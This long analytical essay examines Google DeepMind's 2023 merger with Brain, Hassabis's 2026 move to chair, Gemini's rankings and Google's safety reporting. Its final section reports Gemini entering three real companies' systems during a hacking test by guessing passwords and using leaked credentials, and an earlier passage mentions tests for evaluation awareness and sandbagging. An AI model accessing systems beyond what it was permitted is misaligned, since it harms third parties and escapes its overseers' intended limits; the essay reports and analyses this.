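The new post of chair is harder to interpret. DeepMind had not previously had a chair separate from its management, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. In an ordinary company, the chair leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Hassabis's role is to advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, and to work with Pichai on strategy for AGI. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, so presumably Pichai, rather than Hassabis, could dismiss him.

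In a memo quoted by Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu told staff that the laboratory's mission had not changed. He wrote that his main concern was a clear path to delivering Gemini's planned models on the way to AGI, and that this required the unit to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Alphabet's shares fell by 4% or 5% that day. Dean's departure became public within minutes of the news about Hassabis, so the fall is poor evidence of what investors thought about Hassabis.

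Hassabis wrote that he had chosen to hand over the daily work so he could concentrate on the arrival of AGI. Two people familiar with his thinking said that nobody had forced him out and that he had never found much satisfaction in being a technology executive (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). He had been passing responsibility for Gemini and consumer products to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year. The Information argued that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day.

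Even if the choice was genuine, it may also have suited Google very well. Google's models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and an executive told Albergotti that people at Google expected the change to speed up development. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Albergotti's sources described the same year of gradual change, but in the engineer's account Google was driving it.

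### Absorption or autonomy?

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View. They said that without its own chief executive, DeepMind was losing some of its independence and becoming part of the wider company. One called the change a "small step" in a gradual trend, and said many colleagues were upset about losing Hassabis and some of DeepMind's separate identity. London staff had heard rumours of such a shift for months.

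A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to Mountain View. The spokesperson said Google DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and that it remained committed to London, where Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay.

The promise about London is credible. Hassabis wrote that he would work from the laboratory's new London offices, and Google had no obvious reason to abandon hundreds of researchers there. But the engineers were mainly worried about where Google would make decisions, and the person who now made most of those decisions had moved from London to Google's headquarters.

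The claim of separate leadership is weaker, because Kavukcuoglu is still Google's chief AI architect. As well as running the laboratory, he has to get its models into Google's products. If a research project and a product need the same chips, he has to weigh them against each other, and he answers to Pichai for both. But he had spent thirteen years at DeepMind and built some of its best-known early systems, so he is hardly an outsider whom Google imposed on the scientists. His appointment could equally be described as DeepMind's people taking over Google's AI.

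Research autonomy is the hardest of the three promises to check. Kavukcuoglu may give researchers a lot of freedom, as Google did for most of the first decade it owned DeepMind. But Pichai has repeatedly reorganized the unit by memo. He added Brain in 2023 and more model builders and the Gemini app in 2024, then changed the unit's leadership in 2026. Researchers therefore have autonomy only in the work he keeps in the unit, and the responsibility team was already due to move out.

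I think the engineers are right that authority moved to California, though three anonymous employees in an unhappy week cannot speak for the whole laboratory. The move may have happened earlier than they say. If Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory, as The Information reported, much of the authority had moved by the time Hassabis gave up his title. DeepMind had already lost its separate management in April 2023. Hassabis supported that change and gained a much larger organisation in return.

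## The argument that beneficial AGI required the merger

Hassabis spent six years trying to take DeepMind out of Google. Two years after the talks ended, he told his staff that joining Google's own researchers would bring the benefits of AGI sooner. Neither he nor Pichai seems to have written out a full argument that the merger was necessary. They have defended it piecemeal, in memos from April 2023, interviews over the next three years, and further memos from August 2026. Their remarks contain most of an argument but leave out the steps that most need defending.

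### Why Hassabis changed his mind

In 2017 the founders argued that they should leave Google because a mission to build AGI did not belong inside a consumer-internet company. Google wanted its researchers to improve search and YouTube. The founders wanted to work mainly on science and to have trustees decide what happened to AGI, but they still expected Google to pay.

The 2017 case for independence and the 2023 case for the merger both rest on the premise that AGI is achievable, possibly dangerous, and far too expensive for a group of scientists to build alone. In 2017 the founders thought a laboratory could get what it needed from Google by contract, but by 2023 Hassabis was arguing for a single organisation.

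In Mallaby's account, Hassabis came to believe after the failed talks that the kind of governance structures he had been negotiating would fail in a crisis. He thought it was better to work more closely with Google and earn its leaders' trust, which would give him a say in their decisions. On this view, he had spent six years negotiating the wrong thing, because a charter would not settle a disagreement among powerful people about what to do with AGI, whereas someone they trusted might.

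This argument has some merit. OpenAI's directors had full legal control in November 2023, but within days they had to reverse their decision to fire Sam Altman. Hassabis had also begun to doubt independent boards after the dispute over hospital records, well before Google ended the talks, so he did not invent that doubt to excuse the failed bid.

But he was comparing the worst case for boards with the best case for trust. A chief executive's trust in a colleague can also fail in a crisis, when the company has most to lose by listening. That failure is harder to see from outside, because managers can stop listening to a colleague without telling anyone, whereas they have to defeat a board with legal powers more or less in public, as OpenAI's did. Hassabis could also have earned Pichai's trust and had trustees as well, if Google had been willing to grant them.

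### What the leaders said, and what they left out

The memos of 20 April 2023 are mostly about speed. Hassabis told staff that AI, and eventually AGI, could bring one of the greatest transformations in history. He said that building it safely meant solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time, so the laboratory needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify how it made decisions. The new unit would combine the two groups' talent with Google's computing power. In the message he and Hassabis shared with employees, Pichai promised more capable and safer systems. He explained how merging the teams would speed up progress, but not how it would make the systems safer.

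That summer, Patel, in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, asked Hassabis whether Google had merged the laboratories in reaction to ChatGPT. Hassabis agreed that the merger came after ChatGPT but called the connection indirect. He said the public's response to chatbots had confirmed that AI was moving beyond research and becoming useful in everyday life. Google therefore needed to focus more on products and streamline its work, he said, and "the obvious conclusion of that was to do the merger". This is about as close as he has come to calling it necessary. On the day the merger was announced, Alba and Love had described it more bluntly as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

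The table sets out the premises a full argument would need.

| Premise | What the leaders have said | Stated, or left to the reader? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is coming and will transform society | Hassabis said so in April 2023, and in August 2026 called AGI "close at hand" | Stated |
| Building it safely takes a leading laboratory's computers, talent and speed | Hassabis wrote that safe AI is a hard engineering problem that calls for greater speed | Partly stated, with no account of why speed helps safety |
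| Only full union with Google could supply these | Both men wrote that the merger would speed up progress | Left to the reader |
| Products improve the research and pay for it | Hassabis described a "feedback loop" between products and research | Improvement stated, payment mostly assumed |
| People at the frontier can steer AGI to good ends | Hassabis hopes to "help influence what is to come" | Partly stated |
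| Google's influence will do more good than its competing does harm | Nothing direct | Left to the reader |

The last premise is easy to overlook because the others can seem sufficient. Without it, the merger could have been essential to Google's position in the race and still have left everyone else worse off.

### A forecast that barely moved

In 2023 Hassabis told Patel he would not be surprised to see something like AGI within ten years. By April 2026 he saw a "very good chance" of it within five, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He likes to describe AGI's effect as ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, arriving ten times as fast.

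Hassabis has an interest in people believing this forecast, but three years of rapid progress have made it more credible. But it does not explain his change of mind. He told the same interviewer that the estimate had hardly moved since 2010, when Legg predicted that AGI would take about twenty years. If so, the founders already expected AGI around 2030 when they spoke at Aviemore in 2017, and that expectation had led them to conclude that DeepMind should leave Google.

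AGI could also be transformative without being beneficial, as Hassabis knows. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he expects a shakeout of ten or fifteen years before the good years. That shakeout raises much the same questions that Suleyman raised at SpaceX in 2015 about who suffers and who decides.

The likely route to AGI changed after 2017. In a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis said that the success of transformers at language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years. He had expected machines to need some experience of acting in the world, through robots or simulations, before they could understand language, but they could learn from text on the internet, with some correction from human testers. That made AI a commercial technology that a company could improve by spending more money.

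This is a good reason to reconsider the 2017 plan. A fixed endowment can sustain a laboratory that depends mainly on new ideas, but may not sustain one that has to keep buying more computing power. The $15 billion in the term sheet would have covered DeepMind's actual costs up to 2022, then become less adequate every year. This financial argument explains why Hassabis needed a richer partner, but it has no bearing on whether that partner should also have the final say over AGI.

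### Does safer AI need faster AI?

The link between speed and safety is the weakest part of the 2023 memos. One defence of it is that researchers can study a dangerous ability properly only by working with a model that has it, and outsiders usually get late and limited access to a company's best models. Hassabis offered another in April 2026, when he told the video journalist Cleo Abram that nobody fully understands a system until millions of people have tried it, however good the company's internal testing. If so, a laboratory that never released anything would miss faults that the public would find quickly.

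The objection comes from Hassabis himself. In the 2023 memo, speed was part of how the laboratory would build AI safely. At Stanford three years later, he described speed as what made safety so hard. He said that progress was running ahead of understanding, and that leading scientists could not agree on even a short list of the checks that AI needs. He also said that a laboratory that takes longer to make a model safer puts itself at a disadvantage.

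He could reconcile the two by arguing that a laboratory has to be fast to stay at the frontier, and that only laboratories at the frontier can do the most useful safety research or influence how others behave, even though speed does not make any particular model safer. That premise is easier to defend but narrower, since it implies only that some people who worry about AGI ought to be at the frontier. By 2023 some already were, at Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded largely out of concern about safety. Hassabis would need a further reason why DeepMind had to be at the frontier too, even if that meant giving up its separate management.

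### Computers without a parent company

OpenAI and Anthropic are counterexamples to the claim that a laboratory needs a parent company. Both reached the frontier without one, and by August 2026 both had passed Google. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that significantly advanced the state of the art.

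A defender of the merger can answer that OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money and computers, and that Anthropic took billions from Amazon and Google. This is correct, and it rules out the idea that DeepMind could have built AGI on the $5 billion its founders hoped to raise when they planned to leave Google. But it shows only that a serious competitor needed the money and chips of at least one very large technology company.

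Taking money from such a company is still different from being owned by it. Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's entire staff in 2023, but it could not dismiss the directors or merge OpenAI with a research group of its own. Anthropic took money from two competing companies, so it could turn to one if the other became difficult. Pichai could combine DeepMind with Brain just by sending a memo, because Google was DeepMind's sole owner and sole source of computers.

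Google's investment in Anthropic is also awkward for the necessity argument, because it shows that Google was willing to finance a frontier laboratory it did not control. The comparison is not exact, since Google was buying a minority stake in Anthropic, whereas releasing DeepMind would have meant giving up a company it already owned. That difference explains why Google preferred to keep DeepMind, but it does not show that AGI required the merger.

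An even closer comparison appeared in August 2026. In the memo that moved Hassabis out of daily management, Pichai also announced that Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers, were leaving to start an independent public benefit corporation to work on discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Google would be a founding investor and would supply cloud computing. DeepMind's founders had asked for something strikingly similar in 2017, an independent company with a public purpose and a scientific agenda that used Google's money and computers. Google's stake in Dean's company and the investors' rights are not public. Google was giving up much less this time, because Dean's company does not take Gemini with it, but it evidently had no objection in principle to such an arrangement.

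Hassabis himself weakened the premise in 2023, when he told Patel that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had language models of roughly the same ability before ChatGPT came out. If that is right, DeepMind had reached the frontier while it was still a separate company, and the merger was at most a way to stay there. Hassabis may, however, have been flattering DeepMind.

Training costs were rising steeply, and Google did not have enough chips for two frontier projects at once. Hassabis told Patel that AI had entered an engineering phase and that even a company as large as Google had to choose which projects to back. He also described plans to remove duplicated work. He gave a similar account in April 2026, when, according to The Next Web, he credited the laboratory's faster pace to combining Brain's computing resources with DeepMind's research culture, and to a return to start-up habits.

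DeepMind and Brain could have built Gemini as a joint project without merging. Hassabis said the two groups had often collaborated over the previous decade and that there was "massive respect" on both sides. But a joint project would have had two bosses, each with other researchers who wanted the same chips, and Pichai would have had to settle their disputes. Merging the groups was a sensible solution and may have been the best one available in April 2023.

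The merger was the best available option partly because Google had already refused to make DeepMind independent. Frontier AI did not require a sole owner in the way it arguably required tens of thousands of chips, since two of the three leading laboratories did not have one.

### What products do for research

Hassabis's argument about products contradicts what he and his co-founders believed in 2017, when they saw Google's products as a distraction from AGI. In 2023 he told Patel that building better products and building AGI had become "very complementary". His example was a universal assistant, a program that could plan a trip, book it and remember what its user liked last time. Building one would require better planning, memory and reasoning, which he thought AGI also needed. Researchers would then learn from users where the system failed, in what he called a "neat feedback loop".

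The argument was reasonable in 2023 and remains fairly strong. In April 2026 Hassabis still listed planning, better memory, continuous learning and consistency among the advances AGI required, and any company selling an assistant would want all four.

The loop does not reward everything AGI might need, though, because customers pay for what is useful this year. When Hassabis gave up his post, Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, wrote that Google needed to catch up in coding to be competitive. Shipper thought Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models, which learn how an environment behaves so that a machine can plan within it. Shipper was an outsider guessing at Hassabis's priorities, but Hassabis had told Abram only months earlier that he thought the ability to search and reason on top of such models was essential, and that nobody had yet fully worked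 out how to do it. If the most important research problem doesn't lead to the most valuable product, a laboratory that depends on its products will tend to prioritize the product.

DeepMind also probably did not have to join Google to benefit from the loop. When Patel asked how running an Alphabet company differed from running a part of Google, Hassabis answered that it had been "pretty similar" so far. DeepMind's applied team had already launched hundreds of improvements in Google's products from outside. Hassabis said the merger made the collaboration closer and allowed more ambitious work, which is a weaker claim than saying the merger was necessary.

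The other half of the premise is that products pay for the research. Google's profits did pay for DeepMind's research, and they also allowed it to give some results away, with AlphaFold the best example. DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and put them in a free public database. Hassabis said at Stanford that about three million researchers in 190 countries had used it. He estimated that the data could have been worth billions if DeepMind had kept it private. He praised Google's executives for agreeing at once to give it away, and doubted that every company would have done the same.

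The praise seems deserved, since a start-up short of money might well have sold access to the AlphaFold database. But DeepMind built AlphaFold and opened the database before the merger, while it was a separate company whose researchers could mostly ignore products. AlphaFold is also Hassabis's favourite example of AI that has clearly done good. It is strong evidence that a rich and patient owner can help a laboratory benefit the world, and some evidence that the owner did not have to absorb the laboratory first.

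### Who does the steering?

Even if the merger did put Google DeepMind at the frontier, that alone would not show that it made AGI more likely to be beneficial, and Hassabis's description of the race makes this harder to show. At Stanford he called the competition among AI companies possibly the most ferocious there had ever been, with a contest between the United States and China on top of it. He said that the laboratories were in a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in game theory where each player makes the choice that is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.

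In a simple version, Google and one rival can each wait until they understand a model well or race to release it. The numbers here are invented, and only their order matters. Higher numbers are better for Google.

| | The rival waits | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Google waits | 3 | 1 |
| Google races | 4 | 2 |

Google does better by racing whether the rival waits (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for the rival, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have preferred the 3 they could have had by waiting together. A rule that took more than one point from every racer would change this. With a penalty of 1.5, racing would bring Google 2.5 if the rival waited and 0.5 if it raced, while waiting would still bring 3 and 1, so waiting would be the better choice in both columns.

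If this is accurate, Google had a compelling reason to compete, but competing helped produce the worse outcome. A faster Google gives OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to move faster too. Google's need to compete does not make competing good for humanity.

Hassabis's best reply is that Google was going to race whatever he did, because it had Brain, the chips, and an advertising business to defend. If he had stood aside in 2023, someone else would have led Google's effort, quite possibly someone who had thought less about the dangers. Accepting the merger put Hassabis, who had worried about AGI for most of his life, in charge of one of the few organisations able to build it. This reply also supplies at least part of the missing premise, since the harm from Google's speed would have happened anyway and Hassabis added better judgement.

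That is a respectable argument, and many people who take jobs at AI companies reason the same way. Its value depends on whether the person can change what the company does and stays in the job until the important decisions are made.

The evidence on the first point is mixed. Hassabis seems to have had great influence over research and its organisation at Google. His influence faced a harder test in early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept any lawful military use of their models. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a research scientist at the laboratory, describes sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight that Google could offer instead. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. By Turner's account nothing came of it, and in April Google signed a deal without restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

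The founders had made a ban on military use a condition of the 2014 sale, so it was one of the main things that a say in Google's decisions was supposed to protect. Turner's account is limited as evidence because Turner was campaigning against the deal and warns that readers cannot check the descriptions of private conversations. Nobody outside knows what Hassabis said to Pichai. He may have argued against the deal and lost. He may also have come to support it, since he told Abram that same month that he wanted to support all democratically elected governments, though the uses he hoped for were in health, education and energy. If he lost the argument, his influence was not enough to protect the ban, and if he changed his mind, the protection had depended on one man's opinion. Trustees bound by a written purpose could also have changed their minds, but they would have had to explain how the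 new policy fitted that purpose.

On the second point, Hassabis gave up daily control of the laboratory in August 2026, in the same memo in which he said AGI was close. Pichai wrote that Google had to speed up its frontier work and also shape the future of AGI, and that the new roles would let it do both. Kavukcuoglu would run the models, and Hassabis would work on shaping AGI's future.

This division of labour is hard to reconcile with the reason for moving closer to Google. Hassabis was supposed to be able to steer AGI because he led the people who were building it. After August he had influence with Pichai, a distinguished title and a great public reputation, but Kavukcuoglu led the researchers. The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* joked that Hassabis had "ascended into Google heaven".

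A kinder reading is that, as chief scientist of Alphabet, Hassabis may have more time to work with governments and other laboratories' leaders than he had when he was responsible for release dates. That work may be necessary for a problem shared by several companies and countries. But if he can shape AGI better from outside the management of a frontier laboratory, then leading one was less important than the case for the merger implied.

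### The laboratory he says he wanted

In 2025 Hassabis told The Guardian that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers did "more things like AlphaFold" and perhaps cured cancer. When Abram read this back to him, he stood by it. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of AGI in something like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund jointly. They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next. This might have taken a decade or two longer, but in the meantime people would have benefited from systems built for single purposes, such as finding drugs or new materials.

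He repeated the idea at Stanford, describing it as what he would have done with a magic wand, but put the delay at perhaps ten years. There is good reason to think he means it. He had imagined a secluded project of elite scientists since before Google bought DeepMind, so he did not invent the idea in response to complaints about the race. The idea is also inconvenient for the head of a Google division, because it implies that his employer released its main AI products too early. He has also called for government regulation that can change as quickly as the technology.

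But he also told Patel in 2023 that DeepMind had differed from Alphabet's other bets, which were meant to become independent businesses outside Google. "That was never the goal or the remit for us," he said. In fact, the founders had told their whole staff that DeepMind was separating from Google. His statement may be literally true, since they had wanted a public-interest company rather than a business, but a listener who didn't know this history would have wrongly concluded that DeepMind had never sought independence, and the merger would have looked like a natural next step.

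In the same interview he called himself "an incredibly competitive person" who wanted to be first, though responsibly. He also said he had chosen Google in 2014 because its computers would let DeepMind push its research "as fast as possible". That was almost two years before OpenAI existed, when DeepMind had few serious rivals and was under much less pressure to race. He does not sound like someone who wanted to spend an extra decade checking each step. He may, however, have wanted speed in the early stages and caution only near the end, since he told Abram he would have slowed down the latter stages.

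In a single answer to Abram, he moved from regret about the race to something like approval. After describing the CERN-style project he would have preferred, he said the race had sped up progress, given the public models only three to six months behind the best in the laboratories, and let society get used to AI gradually instead of meeting AGI all at once. He called himself a scientist first, but also "a pragmatic engineer" who had to deal with the world as he found it.

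All of this is what one would expect from a man trapped by circumstances, but also from one who wants to race. In the prisoners' dilemma, a player who sincerely wants everyone to wait will still race, and will honestly say he wishes he did not have to. A player who enjoys racing and expects to win has every reason to say the same, because expressing regret has no downside for him, makes him look more trustworthy than his rivals, and shifts responsibility from his choices to the situation. An observer therefore cannot use the regret to tell which of them is speaking. Hassabis probably has both motives.

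The pressure was real by 2023, but DeepMind and Google had partly created it. Selling to Google gave Hassabis the computers he needed but alarmed Musk, who went on to help create OpenAI, DeepMind's strongest competitor. When OpenAI succeeded, Google hurried out Bard and merged its laboratories.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what someone wants than expressions of regret. A player who truly prefers waiting should want a penalty on racing that applies to everyone, including himself, because it would give him the outcome he says he wants, while one who expects to win should prefer rules that are voluntary or easy to satisfy. The standards body Hassabis proposed in 2026 falls between the two, because outsiders would check Google's models too, but only voluntarily at first. At Stanford he added that the leading laboratories should probably inform the rules, since they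 see the newest developments first. This is true, but a company hoping for lenient rules would make the same request.

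## What the Gemini push delivered

The memos announcing the merger in April 2023 promised faster progress, safer systems and the benefits of AGI, which Hassabis usually describes as scientific advances such as new medicines. By late 2026, Google DeepMind had more than three years of results to compare with those promises.

### From the first Gemini to Gemini 3

Google released the first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. It reported that the largest, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90% on MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But Gemini produced 32 worked answers to each question before settling on one, while GPT-4 answered once, after seeing five examples. When tested the same way as GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored slightly lower, at 83.7%. The public could not use Ultra until February 2024.

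Rankings by outsiders are better evidence. One of the best known comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro took first place there in August 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in March 2025. Gemini 3 followed in November 2025. Nolan writes that it outperformed all its rivals, and that its test results and Gemini's fast-growing audience led OpenAI to declare its own "code red".

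The alarm at OpenAI was the merger's clearest success on speed, since ChatGPT had caused the same alarm at Google three years earlier. It also fits the prisoners' dilemma Hassabis described at Stanford. Google had reorganised itself to catch OpenAI, and once it did, OpenAI hurried too, releasing GPT-5.2 in December.

### The missing model of summer 2026

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and then no other large model for more than seven months. At its annual developers' conference in May, it presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still in testing in August. In the meantime, Google released three of its smaller, cheaper Flash models. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that the best of them ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one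 or two Chinese laboratories.

Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google not giving coding enough priority. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Its rivals were working on coding and on agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and those skills soon turned out to matter for consumer products too.

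If the engineer is right, Google's ownership contributed to the delay. Hassabis had argued that products would lead researchers to work on the abilities AGI needs, but search, Google's most valuable product, seems to have led them away from one. An independent DeepMind would have had no search traffic to protect, but it might still have missed coding, as the old DeepMind had missed language models.

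### Gemini 4

The slump was short. On 30 September Google began giving selected customers access to Gemini 4 Argon, which put Google back among the top three laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A second model, Carbon, took first place four weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google did not open Carbon to the public until 10 November, when Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced it for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

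Within about a week, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed Carbon, ending Google's lead. Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked it third.

| Date in 2026 | Google's best model on the index | Score | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
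| 27 October, new version of the index | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | Sixth, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | First, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | Third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |

In rankings like the one in the second row, a lead of a point or two depends a good deal on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index on 27 October from nine tests, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Argon and GPT-6 Astra had tied on the old version but were seven points apart on the new one, although neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis also works with Google DeepMind, and in November it launched a test that DeepMind had designed, though that test is not part of the index.

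Ordinary users like Gemini more than the index suggests. In the Arena votes for 16 to 22 November, Carbon, Argon and Neon took the top three places and Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report in Chinese. The report notes that the votes measure taste, not ability, and that some of the gaps are within the margin of error.

Google had also largely repaired its weakness in coding. Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents, and Anthropic's two best models both scored 58. Tasks cost an average of $6.86 each with Neon, compared with $12.61 and $15.47 for the Anthropic models.

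### How much the merger contributed

Nobody can observe how DeepMind would have developed without the merger, and comparing Google's models before and after April 2023 doesn't isolate the merger's effect because too much else changed at the same time. Google's leaders had just begun to treat language models as urgent because of ChatGPT, and they were about to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing. They would probably have done both without the merger.

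Results since the merger do not isolate its effect either. The merged laboratory produced the leading model of November 2025, the failures of the following summer and the recovery in October, and its structure cannot explain differences that large within a year. Kavukcuoglu's promotion can also have contributed little to Gemini 4. Argon appeared eight weeks after he took over, but Google had already said in the summer that it was training the new generation.

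The merger's most plausible contribution was to spare DeepMind and Brain an argument over scarce chips in 2023, when Google was furthest behind. That probably saved Google time, perhaps a good deal of it, but there is no way to measure how much.

A high ranking is also weak evidence of benefit to anyone outside Google. When Carbon came out, people with access to it could use a model that scored 59 instead of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. On that measure, Google's return to the top gave them one extra point for less than three weeks. Customers may have gained more from price competition, as the cost of Neon's coding suggests, but cheaper software was not what the founders meant by beneficial AGI.

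The size of Gemini's audience raises the same problem. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026. By late October Alphabet put the figure at more than 1 billion, up from 650 million a year earlier. But much of this growth came while Google's models were falling behind, so the audience probably owes a lot to Google's phones, browser and search engine. Hill-Smith told Nolan that Google could do very well out of AI even without a frontier model, because it also owns the chips, the data centres and the applications. If so, Google's business needed a leading laboratory less than the urgency of 2023 implied.

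### Safety reports at release

In July 2023, three months after the merger, Google and other AI companies promised at the White House, among other things, to publish a safety report with every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing best. Each report was to cover tests for dangerous abilities, the model's limitations and attempts to make it misbehave. Google made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

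Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote Google as telling them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. A week later Google had still not published one, and it would not say whether British or American government testers had examined the model. According to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing report on 3 April by saying that Google considered the release "experimental". But anyone could use the model, and Google was advertising it as its most capable yet.

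Google published a short report, known as a model card, on 16 April. The card did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google amended it to refer to unnamed external testers. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, thought the card's lack of detail might mean that Google had released the model before it finished testing. A less worrying possibility, he thought, was that Google had finished but was holding back the results until every user had access. Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family".

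The delay of about three weeks mattered because the pledge was useful only if outsiders could read the report when a model reached the public. The episode is also relevant to the April 2023 claim that speed would help safety. Google had apparently done at least some of the tests but did not publish the results in time.

Its record has improved since then. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is dated the same month as the model's release and, by its own account, gives more essential information than earlier cards. The separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies Google's safety framework to the model. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro also appeared in the month of that model's release.

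Google went much further for Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach on 13 October, two weeks after the first customers got the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, runs to more than 90 pages. It has sections on independent testing, whether the model notices that it is being tested, and whether it deliberately does badly, as well as a long assessment of the danger that people might lose control of the model. It finds that Argon does not significantly speed up AI research as a whole, although Google has begun to automate parts of that research.

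That is a different class of document from the 2025 card. Its weakness is that it describes Argon, and within the month Google released Carbon, a considerably stronger model that scored nine points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. If Google still writes a full report only once per family, the report on Gemini 4 will cover the first and weakest of its large models. A company that releases four models in seven weeks would find it hard to do better. The 2023 memos did not address this conflict between speed and safety.

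### What outside graders found

About twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules on AI, asks a panel of researchers to grade the leading companies on safety. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in July 2025. Hardin (2025) says in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* that this was partly because OpenAI had become more open, for example by publishing its whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind has ranked third since then, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

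Google DeepMind's overall safety score has hardly changed. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave it 2.08, a C. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it 2.01, also a C, against 2.66 for Anthropic and 2.28 for OpenAI. The later edition had one more panel member and two new measures, so the small fall is not meaningful.

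Between the two editions, Google DeepMind's grade for sharing information rose from C to B-, which matches its better record of publishing reports. Its grade for its safety framework fell from C+ to C. Reviewers credited Google with extending the framework to cover manipulation, models that resist control, and use inside the company. But one reviewer judged that Google had in effect cancelled an earlier commitment to pause if a model became too dangerous. The panel also found it unclear which body inside Google could stop a release against its executives' wishes. Hassabis had said publicly that he would support a pause if other companies agreed to one.

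Google DeepMind got a D both times for its planning for the most extreme dangers, including loss of control over AI. No company did better than D+ in July 2026. The founders had wanted to build AGI themselves because of those dangers.

The panel that assigns these grades includes well-known critics of the industry and relies mainly on what companies publish, which it cannot check. A laboratory with excellent private safeguards but poor paperwork would do badly. Still, the index applies the same standards to Google DeepMind and to two laboratories that no technology company owns, and both of those scored higher. Belonging to Google has therefore not given DeepMind visibly better safety practice than these independent rivals.

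Google does have a clear advantage on one narrower measure, how often a model invents an answer. Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In October the rate was 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of the whole test. Argon's figure was about 2%, though it answered fewer questions correctly. For a person asking about a medicine or a legal deadline, this reliability may matter more than anything in a safety framework.

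### The break-ins of May 2026

In May 2026 Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking skills (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular, an outside firm, ran the test, in which Gemini had to retrieve information from an invented company's software. The invented company shared its name with a real one, and Irregular had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it entered protected systems with login details it had found in a public collection of code. It stopped each time once it had worked out that the company was real.

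The test's designers were mostly to blame. Gemini was doing what they had asked, and it was right to stop, though a more cautious model would have checked whose systems it was attacking before it started. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were involved in similar incidents in Irregular's tests, so the break-ins do not show that Google's models are more dangerous than others.

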